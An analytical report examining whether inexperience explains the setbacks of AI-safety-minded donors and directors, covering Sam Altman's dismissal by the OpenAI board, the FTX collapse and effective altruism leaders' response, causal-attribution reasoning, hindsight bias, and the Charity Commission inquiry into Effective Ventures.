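# Inexperience as an explanation for the setbacks of AI safety advocates in boardrooms and politics

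## What the charge of inexperience claims and how to test it

Inexperience is a common explanation for the setbacks that people worried about severe risks from artificial intelligence have suffered on boards and in politics. Critics who offer it say these people lost because they were too young or too new to the work. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, called that board "fairly small and inexperienced". Courthouse News reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had looked to him like a place run by amateurs. Ilya Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal as a director, has also blamed the board's inexperience for part of what went wrong.

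The charge covers donors, directors and lobbyists whose opinions vary, but who all gave money, took a board seat or lobbied partly to reduce severe risks from AI. This report calls them "safety-minded actors". Many come out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford, and at first it mostly looked for the charities that do most for the world's poor per pound given. Some members then argued that preventing a catastrophe that could end or cripple civilisation would do even more good, and donors in the movement became early funders of AI safety research. EA recruited heavily at universities and urged students to plan whole careers around its causes, so people in their twenties and early thirties often ran its organisations and spent large budgets.

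The argument rests mostly on three events. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among EA's largest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. A year after the bankruptcy, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, then reversed the decision within five days. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models.

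### Four things the word covers

Youth is the most visible form of inexperience and probably the weakest explanation, since age alone does not lose votes. It matters when it is a proxy for something else, such as having had less time to encounter a fraudster or having less standing with the older people whose help one needs.

Lack of board experience is a different kind of inexperience. Laurie Yoler, who has sat on the boards of more than 25 Silicon Valley companies, told MacLellan that every board needs members who can deal with big partners, employees, conflicts of interest and the relationship between the board and its chief executive. None of this requires knowledge of AI. Political experience instead teaches who in a legislature can stop a bill, at what stage, and what that person wants in return.

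The narrowest kind of experience is practice at the particular task, such as removing a chief executive or persuading a reluctant governor to sign a bill. It is also the most directly relevant to the result. A director who has served on boards for 20 years may still lack it, having never dismissed a chief executive.

A person can have one of these kinds of experience and lack another. Of the directors who dismissed Altman, Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, Helen Toner directed strategy at a Georgetown University centre for security and technology, and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. D'Angelo knew first-hand what a chief executive does, but that did not amount to practice in dismissing one. Toner's knowledge of policy would have helped her more in a legislative hearing than in a quarrel with investors. Experience can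 be just as uneven within a team. Scott Wiener, the state senator who carried SB 1047, was a seasoned legislator, whether or not the advocates around him were experienced.

Two related complaints differ from the charge of inexperience. MacLellan regretted that the board no longer had big names on it, such as its former members Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman. Such people would have brought some skill, but also influence with investors and staff, which an unknown director does not gain from practice. Fortune (2023) reported the other complaint: more than 500 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter that accused the board of lacking competence. This differs from inexperience because experienced people can be incompetent and a novice sometimes does a thing well the first time.

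### Four questions

Testing the charge requires answering four questions. What experience did the advocates lack? What avoidable error did they make as a result? Would avoiding it have changed the outcome? Did experienced people in the same position do better?

An answer to the first question has to name a task, so "they were young" is not enough. Answering the second requires identifying an error that the actor could have avoided with what was known and possible at the time. OpenAI's board announced the dismissal on a Friday afternoon, and Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that this deprived the staff of the time and space to talk the change through. The timing looks like a plausible example of such an error, because choosing another day would have been easy and someone who had handled such announcements before would likely have thought of it.

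A real mistake may not have decided the outcome, though many criticisms assume that it did. Altman might have returned even if the board had made its announcement on a Monday. To answer the third question, one has to imagine an experienced actor with the same aims, facts and powers, and ask whether that person would get a different result. If the imagined actor also has more votes or better information, those advantages would explain a better result. Aims are the hardest to hold fixed, because an experienced director might decide not to fight. That would have spared the board a humiliation but left in office a chief executive whom the directors wanted gone. Whether that is a better result depends on what one thinks they were trying to achieve.

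The last question checks the third against actual events. If experienced people with similar access made the same mistake, it is hard to argue that experience would have prevented it. Professional investors, for example, also put money into FTX.

### What a number would require

Epidemiologists and courts face a similar problem when a smoker falls ill and somebody asks whether smoking was to blame in this one case. A common measure is the excess-risk ratio:

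(P1 − P0) / P1

Here P1 is the chance that inexperienced actors fail, and P0 is the chance that experienced ones fail. In an invented example, inexperienced boards fail at some task 90% of the time and experienced boards 60% of the time. The ratio is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.9, or one third. Of ten inexperienced boards, nine fail. Six of those would have failed even with experience, and inexperience accounts for the other three.

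The one third equals the chance that inexperience was necessary for a given failure only under two assumptions, which Tian and Pearl (2000) give in *Probabilities of causation*. They call this chance the probability of necessity and define it as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

One assumption is that nothing else causes both the inexperience and the failure (no confounding). This is doubtful in politics, because newcomers may take on fights that veterans avoid. Suppose that, in the invented example, experienced boards would have failed 80% of the time on the newcomers' harder cases. The right comparison is then between 90% and 80%, and the share of the newcomers' failures attributed to inexperience falls from one third to one ninth.

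The other assumption is monotonicity, which means that inexperience never turns a failure into a success. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) gives the medical parallel of a treatment that should do no worse than a placebo but may harm a patient who is allergic to it. Likewise, a newcomer may occasionally win by trying what a veteran thinks hopeless. If we drop monotonicity but still assume no confounding, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only a range, from one third to four ninths for the invented figures. The upper end assumes that novices would lose all four of the cases in ten that veterans win, and that veterans would lose the one in ten that novices win. Even that is below one half, so inexperience would not pass the civil courts' test of "more probable than not".

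None of the real cases here supplies values for P1 and P0. For the dismissal of Altman, estimating them would require a population of nonprofit boards that had dismissed the celebrated head of a company with a $13 billion investor, and no such population exists. Studies of directors and lobbyists give some idea of what experience is worth in general, but a general rate may not fit a particular case. Tian and Pearl discuss this objection, which the statisticians Freedman and Stark had raised against the use of epidemiological evidence in court because figures for a group leave out what is peculiar to the plaintiff. Tian and Pearl reply that one should use the most specific features for which reliable data exist. That is sensible advice for lung disease, but there are almost no such data for the dismissal of Altman.

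The formula does help by requiring a comparison. A long list of blunders by inexperienced people is evidence only about P1, their chance of failure. If P0, the chance for experienced people, is nearly as high because almost everyone fails at the task, inexperience explains little, however bad the blunders look.

### Other causes

Six other causes compete with inexperience in these cases: unequal power, withheld information, misplaced trust, fraud, bad professional advice and chance.

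Experience probably helps least when the other side has more power. OpenAI's investors had no seats on the board, but OpenAI's employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs, and no amount of boardroom experience could cancel such an offer. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business at Georgetown, told MacLellan that OpenAI's nonprofit structure was sensible but that the pressure to make money from the technology was perhaps too great for it. This is a structural explanation, which attributes the result to who held money, votes, information or legal power, regardless of the skill of the people involved.

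Directors and donors also cannot act on information that managers withhold from them. Misplaced trust is a misjudgement of a person, while fraud also involves someone working to defeat the checks. Lawyers and auditors can give bad advice to clients of any age. Chance can matter too, because a governor who has the final say might have decided differently in another month.

Inexperience can work through several of these rival causes, so arguing for one of them does not automatically rebut the charge. A practised director who senses that a manager is holding something back may know which documents to demand. A novice may pick the wrong lawyer, or follow a good lawyer's advice on a question that isn't legal. Experience can make some difference even when the cause is a lack of power, because a veteran lobbyist who sees that a bill lacks the votes can settle early for a smaller one. The test for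 each rival cause is whether an experienced person would have prevented the setback at that point. A fraud that deceived the auditors, for example, would probably also have deceived a charity trustee with 30 years of service.

The shares of a setback attributed to different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a board loses because it surprised its staff and because a rich partner offered them all jobs, and that it would have won if either had been missing. Both causes were then necessary, so showing that the partner's offer was decisive does not show that the board's mistake made no difference.

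### Judging after the fact

Everyone who assesses these cases knows how they ended, and this distorts judgement in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more likely all along. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how probable each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact, and for most of them that sentence was false. In one group, students who were not told the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. A false report of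 a Gurkha victory raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 comparisons across the events, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the British had lost. Similarly, an old email or a departing colleague's complaint may look like an obvious warning once the company has collapsed.

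The size of the effect is unsettled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failed ones. The successful one, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. Both teams repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people who knew the outcome had to answer as if they did not. The bias is therefore a reason for caution about any claim that the signs were obvious, but it does not show that they were hidden.

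Outcome bias can distort judgments of a decision's quality even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (wrong and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, which appeared even among participants who held that outcomes should not count.

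Pozner told MacLellan she thought the board may have been right to dismiss Altman but may have carried out the dismissal badly. Critics who infer that a decision was foolish because it failed overlook the difference between the decision and its execution.

They have a partial defence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and for a long time outsiders knew very little about what OpenAI's directors had seen. The defence weakens as testimony reveals more of it. Baron and Hershey also remark that people rarely set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. Nobody investigates boards with novice directors where nothing went wrong either, which is another reason nobody knows P1.

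## FTX and the people who missed the warnings, 2018 to 2022

### Two companies and one pool of money

Sam Bankman-Fried ran two cryptocurrency companies. Alameda Research, which started in the autumn of 2017, was a trading firm that traded for its owners' profit. FTX, which opened in May 2019, was an exchange, where customers deposited money and traded with one another. A trading firm may gamble with its own money, but an exchange is supposed to keep its customers' deposits ready for them to withdraw.

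According to evidence at Bankman-Fried's trial, many FTX customers wired their deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and FTX's software let Alameda withdraw other people's money by running its own account far below zero. Federal prosecutors said that the fraud began in 2019 and that the money paid for Alameda's trades, Bankman-Fried's investments, political donations and gifts to charity.

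In late 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet made customers doubt FTX. They rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay, and on 11 November it filed for bankruptcy with more than $8 billion of customer money missing. William MacAskill told the podcast host Spencer Greenberg that more than a million people could not get their money out (*What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal*, 2024).

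MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main charities. He had met Bankman-Fried about ten years earlier, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, and had talked to him about "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, and gave to animal charities and EA organisations.

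Alameda was an EA project from the start. Tara Mac Aulay, one of its co-founders, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nearly all of Alameda's early staff came from the movement, and the founders planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who gave to EA causes, invested $6 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early donor to AI safety, lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million.

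By the end of 2021 investors valued FTX at $40 billion. In 2022 Bankman-Fried opened the FTX Future Fund, which made grants to reduce risks to humanity's survival, including those from AI. It gave away more than $160 million in under nine months. He also spent heavily on elections. MacAskill presented him on podcasts as a successful example of earning to give who planned to donate 99% of his wealth. So Bankman-Fried was acting on safety concerns himself, as well as funding others.

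### The 2018 split

The founders of Alameda fell out within months. In early April 2018 four executives called Bankman-Fried into a meeting in Berkeley, offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive, and said they would leave if he refused. He left without answering and turned them down the next day. The rest of the management team then resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

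TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Its reporter saw the document the executives had prepared for the meeting. In it they accused Bankman-Fried of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance, and wrote that he would "distort the truth for his own gain". Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told TIME that the firm did not know how much money it had and kept no clear record of its trades. Others said that he had made himself sole owner after agreeing to hold 40%, and that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

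These were serious charges, but nobody accused him of stealing customers' money. Alameda traded for itself, and FTX did not open for another year. The people who complained told TIME that they had not warned of a specific crime or foreseen a fraud of this size.

Four people who knew of the conversations said that Mac Aulay and others took their complaints to three leading figures in EA: MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran the Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker. All three declined to answer the magazine's questions or did not reply, so it is hard to reconstruct what they did. Some sources said the leaders treated the affair as an ordinary start-up squabble or as one person's word against another's. In an email from the time, a senior member of the movement wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns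 as "rumor".

Bankman-Fried then sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported that the centre's trustees considered the allegations that year and took no action. He left the board in 2019. One person told TIME that the centre held an internal investigation around that time and that MacAskill conducted part of it.

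### Where MacAskill's account differs

MacAskill gave his own account in April 2024, after a law firm had finished an investigation for Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the centre. In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) says the people who left described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and always wanting to double down. Those complaints are about how he ran a business, but the magazine's sources say they also repeatedly warned MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was dishonest.

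The accounts differ on smaller points too. MacAskill recalls hearing of the dispute only afterwards, but the magazine's sources say the warnings began in the weeks before the April meeting. They also say he knew of inappropriate relationships with subordinates, while he told Greenberg that he had heard of one relationship, in 2022, and had not heard that anything was wrong with it. Bouscal said that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call. MacAskill remembers a tense conversation about a different matter, and says the other person does not think he meant to intimidate them. The magazine links Bankman-Fried's departure from the board to the allegations, but MacAskill describes it as part of a general reform of the board. He says he had earlier asked an investor in Alameda whether Bankman-Fried should leave, and the investor saw no need.

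Neither version is clearly more reliable. The magazine had several sources and some emails, but most of the sources were anonymous and some had been on the losing side. MacAskill asked several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment to check his summary. They told him it was accurate, but they could have agreed to it without noticing what it left out. In both versions, he knew that half of a small company, including all its other managers, had walked out on its founder.

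He gives reasons for having discounted this. Those who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, but Alameda and FTX made Bankman-Fried a billionaire. The investor most closely involved in the dispute kept some money in Alameda. By 2022 several of Bankman-Fried's former critics were trading on FTX, advising the Future Fund or taking its grants. One of them later wrote that he had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried, because his forecasts had turned out so badly.

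A commenter under MacAskill's post rejects this evidence, arguing that anyone who stayed friendly with FTX stayed close to its money, while those who kept away harmed their careers. That is a fair objection to counting the grants and the advisory work as endorsements, but it is weaker against the former colleagues who kept their savings on the exchange, since they stood to lose them. In any case, the success of the business was evidence only against the complaint that Bankman-Fried was bad at business, and did not show that he told investors the truth.

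### FTX's managers

The best evidence that FTX's managers were inexperienced comes from John Ray, who replaced Bankman-Fried on the morning of the bankruptcy. Ray had more than 40 years of legal and restructuring experience and had supervised what was left of Enron after the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. In his first sworn statement to the court, *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". He described the people in charge as "inexperienced, unsophisticated and potentially compromised".

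Ray told the court that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts or of who could sign for them, no accounting department of its own, and no complete record of who worked there. Auditors had approved the 2021 accounts of the two exchange businesses, but Ray told the court not to rely on them, and he could find no audited accounts for Alameda. Alameda's books showed a loan of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and another of $543 million to Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

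The managers plainly lacked practice in running a financial company. An experienced finance director would have known how to keep a list of bank accounts. Inexperience can explain bad bookkeeping, but the criminal case was about fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX, pleaded guilty to fraud soon after the bankruptcy, and Singh pleaded guilty later. In late 2023 a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty. He had publicly assured customers that FTX did not use their deposits the way a bank does, and knowing that such a statement should be true does not require long experience in finance.

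The missing controls were also partly Bankman-Fried's choice. In 2018 his colleagues at Alameda had begun to introduce standard ones, and one told TIME that they kept finding dangerous shortcuts he had taken and often concealed. He let these colleagues resign, although they knew what a trading firm should do.

Experience does not keep managers honest either. MacAskill, who read up on white-collar crime after the collapse, pointed out to Greenberg that Bernie Madoff had chaired the NASDAQ stock exchange before his fraud came to light. He drew on a book by Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor, who argues that executives rarely weigh what they could gain from a fraud against what they could lose, and more often slide into it because nobody around them objects. Soltes gives the example of the investor Ben Horowitz, who says he nearly adopted a payment scheme that sent other people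 to prison, but his lawyer advised against it. Greenberg thought MacAskill was giving too little weight to character, and that some people are several times more likely than others to commit fraud in the same job.

Under Soltes's argument, an experienced lawyer or board could still help by objecting in time. But Bankman-Fried held about 75% of FTX's main exchange company and 90% of Alameda, so he could have overruled or replaced anyone who objected. More experienced managers would probably have left tidier records, but they would have prevented the theft only if they had also been more honest or had enough power to stop him.

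### What professional investors checked

Many experienced investors also trusted Bankman-Fried, which counts against inexperience as the reason EA leaders did. Ray found that FTX's non-US exchange company alone had about 600 outside shareholders, including investment funds, endowments and sovereign wealth funds.

Temasek, Singapore's state investor, has said the most about how it checked FTX. It put $210 million into FTX's international business and $65 million into the American one between October 2021 and January 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore's Temasek Writes Down $275 Million FTX Investment* (2022). Before investing, Temasek spent about eight months on due diligence. It read audited accounts that showed a profit, looked into licensing and money-laundering rules, took advice from outside lawyers and cybersecurity specialists, and gathered opinions on the company and its managers.

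Temasek even asked the right question. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news site, it said it had enquired about "preferential treatment and separation between Alameda and FTX" and received contractually binding confirmations. Temasek accepted these worthless confirmations even though it was a professional investor with every incentive to doubt them.

In November 2022 Temasek wrote off its entire stake in FTX and conceded that its belief in Bankman-Fried's judgement and leadership seemed to have been misplaced. Sequoia Capital, one of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capital firms, wrote off $214 million, and SoftBank reportedly expected to lose about $100 million, according to Asia News Network's *Temasek to write down US$275 million in FTX*. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan also wrote off its stake, according to South China Morning Post's *Temasek suffered reputational damage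 over FTX losses*.

An internal review at Temasek later found no misconduct by the team that had recommended the investment. *Our Chairman's Statement on FTX Internal Review* blamed fraud that FTX had hidden from investors, but the team and senior management took a pay cut.

This comparison is the strongest evidence against the charge of inexperience in the FTX case, but a list of people who lost money leaves out the investors who looked at FTX and declined. It can therefore show that experience was not enough, but not how often professionals failed. The investors also risked little. Temasek's stake was 0.09% of its portfolio, and no outside shareholder held more than 2% of any part of the group, so none had much reason or power to insist on a proper board.

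Venture capitalists also care less about fraud than one might expect, because they count on many of their companies failing, and a company that fails through fraud costs them no more than one that fails honestly. MacAskill told Greenberg that he understood this only after the collapse, when he read a post about it, and that he now trusts venture capitalists' judgement less. The difference between fraud and honest failure matters a great deal to someone lending a movement's good name to a donor. A person used to dealing with investors might have known in 2021 that Sequoia's money was weak evidence of Bankman-Fried's honesty, so inexperience probably did contribute here.

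### The leaders who vouched for him

MacAskill gave the clearest endorsement of Bankman-Fried. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried, who was interested in investing. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill answered "Very much so!" Later that year, MacAskill invited guests to a dinner for his new book and named his "friend" Bankman-Fried as the host. He has since told Greenberg that the two had met alone perhaps half a dozen times and never spent time together as friends.

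Judging whether a large donor is safe to be associated with is a skill that fundraisers at universities and big charities practise. One contributor to the discussion of *Personal reflections on FTX* pointed out that universities often have a specialised team for this, independent of the people who want the money. EA had little of this. Another contributor asked whether anyone had been responsible for collecting worries about Bankman-Fried. A third had assumed it was the team that dealt with disputes between members, but that team was short of staff and had never been set up to examine companies.

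Several people each had some of the evidence. In November 2021, one contributor estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX's customers would lose their money, and he lowered that to 5% in March 2022. He told someone else that FTX was spending recklessly and buying its own tokens to prop up the price, but that person later forgot most of it.

The same contributor, who lost some of his savings in FTX's bankruptcy, gives perhaps the best direct evidence for the charge of inexperience. He had thought about the risks of hackers and bad investments, but he did not know financial regulation, so it never occurred to him that an exchange must keep customers' money separate from its own, or that FTX might not be doing so. In 2023 he came across an article from around 2018 about a broker that had mixed its customers' money with that of an associated trading firm. He wrote that if he had read it in 2021,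 he would probably have suspected FTX of the same thing.

More knowledge of finance could therefore have led people to the right suspicion, but not necessarily to proof. Temasek had the same suspicion, asked, and got a false answer. MacAskill had a similar experience in September 2022, when he learned that Bankman-Fried was seeking money from Saudi investors, found this odd, and asked Singh whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh said no. An experienced investigator would not have stopped at a senior insider's word. But the financial writer Michael Lewis, who had nearly free access to Bankman-Fried while following him for a book, also reported seeing no signs of fraud.

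But the comparison with investors has a flaw, which critics raised within days of the collapse. In the discussion of MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* (2022), one person argued that it was unfair to expect people in EA to foresee the crash when traders who could have made billions by doing so had not. Another replied that the investors may have known more about finance, but MacAskill and the others at the Future Fund knew more about Bankman-Fried's personality and inner circle. Temasek had interviews and audited accounts, whereas EA leaders had heard from former colleagues of Bankman-Fried who had worked with him every day and, if the magazine's sources are right, had called him a liar.

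It is unclear how far those warnings reached. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, whose author left Alameda before FTX began, notes that people who left that early could not have known first-hand about the improper relationship between the two companies. They could pass on only a judgement of Bankman-Fried's character, which was enough to raise doubts about a personal guarantee to Musk but not to predict the theft. That judgement may look more predictive in hindsight, because people who know an outcome readily find relevance in facts that fit it, as Fischhoff's students did with the endings they were given.

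At least one experienced person had heard the same complaints and offers a better comparison. The investor closest to the 2018 dispute knew what the departing managers were saying, but still told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried could stay on the charity's board and kept investing in Alameda. So even someone with financial experience who had heard the warnings did not avoid Bankman-Fried. But the investor did put in less money than before, as a prudent person would with a doubtful partner, while MacAskill tied himself more closely to Bankman-Fried as the fortune grew.

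That suggests money was another cause. A person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. Experienced fundraisers are tempted by money too, but they have the advantage that a well-run charity gives the decision to someone who is less tempted. If MacAskill did help investigate a donor he had brought into the movement, as TIME's source says, that was an avoidable error, and an experienced trustee would probably have noticed the conflict of interest.

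Avoiding these errors and taking a cooler attitude to FTX in 2021 would almost certainly not have let EA leaders save its customers, since they did not run the company, the fraud had begun two years earlier, and investors were already keen. It could have limited the damage to EA's reputation. An experienced leader with the same information might have accepted grants while refusing to vouch for the donor, appear with him or use him as an example. The public would still have associated EA with FTX to some extent, because FTX used the language of EA in its advertisements and Bankman-Fried talked about the movement in interviews without asking permission.

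EA leaders had one more chance to step back in July 2022, when somebody warned them in a private online channel that there was some chance of Bankman-Fried's reputation getting "much, much worse", according to a New Yorker passage quoted by a contributor to MacAskill's discussion. By then the Future Fund had been making grants for months. MacAskill has said that he does not recall the message.

### The Future Fund

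The work of the fund's staff and advisers depended on Bankman-Fried's money, unlike that of people who merely spoke well of him. Beckstead led the fund. MacAskill joined as an unpaid, part-time adviser in January 2022 and helped with strategy and hiring. Both had heard at least some of the 2018 complaints. The fund granted about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

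They showed some caution. Bankman-Fried wanted everything to carry the name FTX Foundation, but MacAskill pushed for a separate name because he thought it unwise to tie a charity to a company, especially a cryptocurrency company. He also opposed Bankman-Fried's plan for a large nonprofit media venture. These objections were sensible, but they concerned branding and projects. Nobody at the fund appears to have been responsible for asking the more important question of whether the donor's wealth was sound.

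Looking back, MacAskill could name few signs that the money was in trouble. In mid-2022 Bankman-Fried told Beckstead that he would give less than planned, but a slump in cryptocurrency prices explained the cut, and he still meant to give about $100 million over the following year.

FTX's governance was easier to check. MacAskill told Greenberg that, as far as he had heard, FTX did not even have a board, and that such a fact is more informative than an opinion of the founder's character. A foundation director used to dealing with corporate donors would probably have asked about the board early on. The answer would have been alarming, but FTX's investors could have asked too, and they bought shares anyway.

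An experienced director with the same warnings could have declined to run the fund or insisted on an outside review of FTX. But Bankman-Fried could have refused the review and hired someone else, and FTX would have given reviewers the same false assurances it gave Temasek. Slower grantmaking might have left fewer organisations dependent on a single donor when the payments stopped, but it would not have changed the source of the money. Prosecutors said that customers' deposits had paid for charitable contributions, and even a well-run foundation would have given those away.

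## What the FTX collapse revealed about Effective Ventures, 2022 to 2024

### Two charities and eleven projects

FTX's money also reached Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States that housed many of EA's best-known organisations. EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for two small projects: 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, and Giving What We Can, which asks them to pledge part of their income. For most of its life EV was called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name it shared with one of its own projects, the team that runs EA's conferences and online forum. By November 2022 it housed eleven projects, including Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford where it held conferences, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group.

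Many people took the projects of Effective Ventures (EV) for independent charities, but legally they were parts of EV, as Cotton-Barratt and Kagan explained in *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF* (2023). If a project ran up a debt or provoked a lawsuit, whichever of EV's two charities housed it was liable. Neither charity had a chief executive, so the heads of all the projects reported directly to the trustees.

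The Companies House register entry *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* shows that the British charity had five trustees, aged about 31 to 41, when FTX failed. They were MacAskill, Beckstead, the OpenAI director Tasha McCauley, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked in research at Oxford, and Claire Zabel, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EV. In January 2023 the American board consisted of Beckstead, Rebecca Kagan and Nicole Ross. According to Effective Ventures, Ross also headed the community health team, which deals with disputes between members of the movement and was part of one of the projects the board oversaw.

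EV had chosen its trustees largely for their knowledge of EA and of fields such as philosophy, and they had little legal experience. Some had served for years, including MacAskill, who had been on the British board since February 2012, and Beckstead, who had served more than eight years in two spells. But the trustees lacked practice at running a large charity, which EV had suddenly become.

The British charity's income rose from £18.6 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the following year, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Effective Ventures Foundation*. OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, which republishes charity data, shows that its staff grew from 29 to 49, and then to 102 by 2023. An experienced board might also have failed to keep up with this growth, but the growth is only a partial excuse. The charity had no dedicated finance team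 until 2022, and £18.6 million was already a lot to manage without one.

### What the regulator found

Eight days after FTX went bankrupt, the trustees reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. A month later the Commission opened a statutory inquiry into the British charity. The Commission examined whether the trustees had protected the charity's money and how they had governed it, including how they handled relationships with funders. It used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and third parties.

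The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) criticises EV's handling of conflicts of interest. Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation and MacAskill advised its Future Fund, and the Commission found it unclear when they were acting for EV and when for the foundation. EV's governing document had rules on conflicts, but trustees and staff had received no formal training in how to recognise or report them. Until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. The Commission also found that EV had not followed its financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew.

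The Commission's other findings favoured the trustees. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. After the collapse, the trustees set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX funding that the charity still held, and excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about it. They also obtained from the National Crime Agency a "defence against money laundering", which protects people who have to deal with money they suspect is criminal. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". It imposed no penalty and gave the charity formal advice.

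The missing disclosure rule was an avoidable error that someone who had served on the board of a large charity would probably have noticed in their first month. But the Commission found that it had caused no harm in practice, so a better rule would hardly have changed how FTX's collapse affected EV. The findings about the crisis also weaken the charge of inexperience, because they concern the same trustees. The trustees did have help from Howie Lempel, the head of 80,000 Hours, whom they made interim chief executive within days. He had spent two years at Yale Law School and had worked on white-collar crime at the Manhattan district attorney's office.

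Zachary Robinson, who became interim chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, has since disclosed a worse lapse. In 2022 some EV projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were in effect using general funds that nobody had allocated to them. EV had no clear procedure for projects that ran out of money. An experienced finance director would have stopped this spending, which left EV in a weaker position when the promised money never came.

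### Repaying the money and breaking up the charities

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was collecting money for FTX's customers and other creditors, reached settlements with both charities. Robinson (2023), in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*, announced that they had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity's share was about $22.5 million, and Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, reported that FTX had asked a Delaware judge to approve that settlement. The British charity returned about $4.2 million. Better conflict-of-interest rules would not have spared EV these payments, because EV could have avoided them only by refusing FTX's money, which would have required the trustees to distrust the donor.

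Every trustee who held office in November 2022 had left by the end of 2024. *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* (2023) explains that he could add little while he had to stay out of everything connected with FTX. MacAskill left a month later for a similar reason, and *Will MacAskill has stepped down as trustee of EV UK* (2023) mentions that finding new trustees had taken longer than expected. One trustee resigned over a safeguarding matter unrelated to FTX. According to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* (2024), McCauley and Zabel had wanted to leave about a year before they did, but stayed until March 2024 to see EV through the crisis. McCauley was therefore still an EV trustee, with a year of crisis management experience, when she voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

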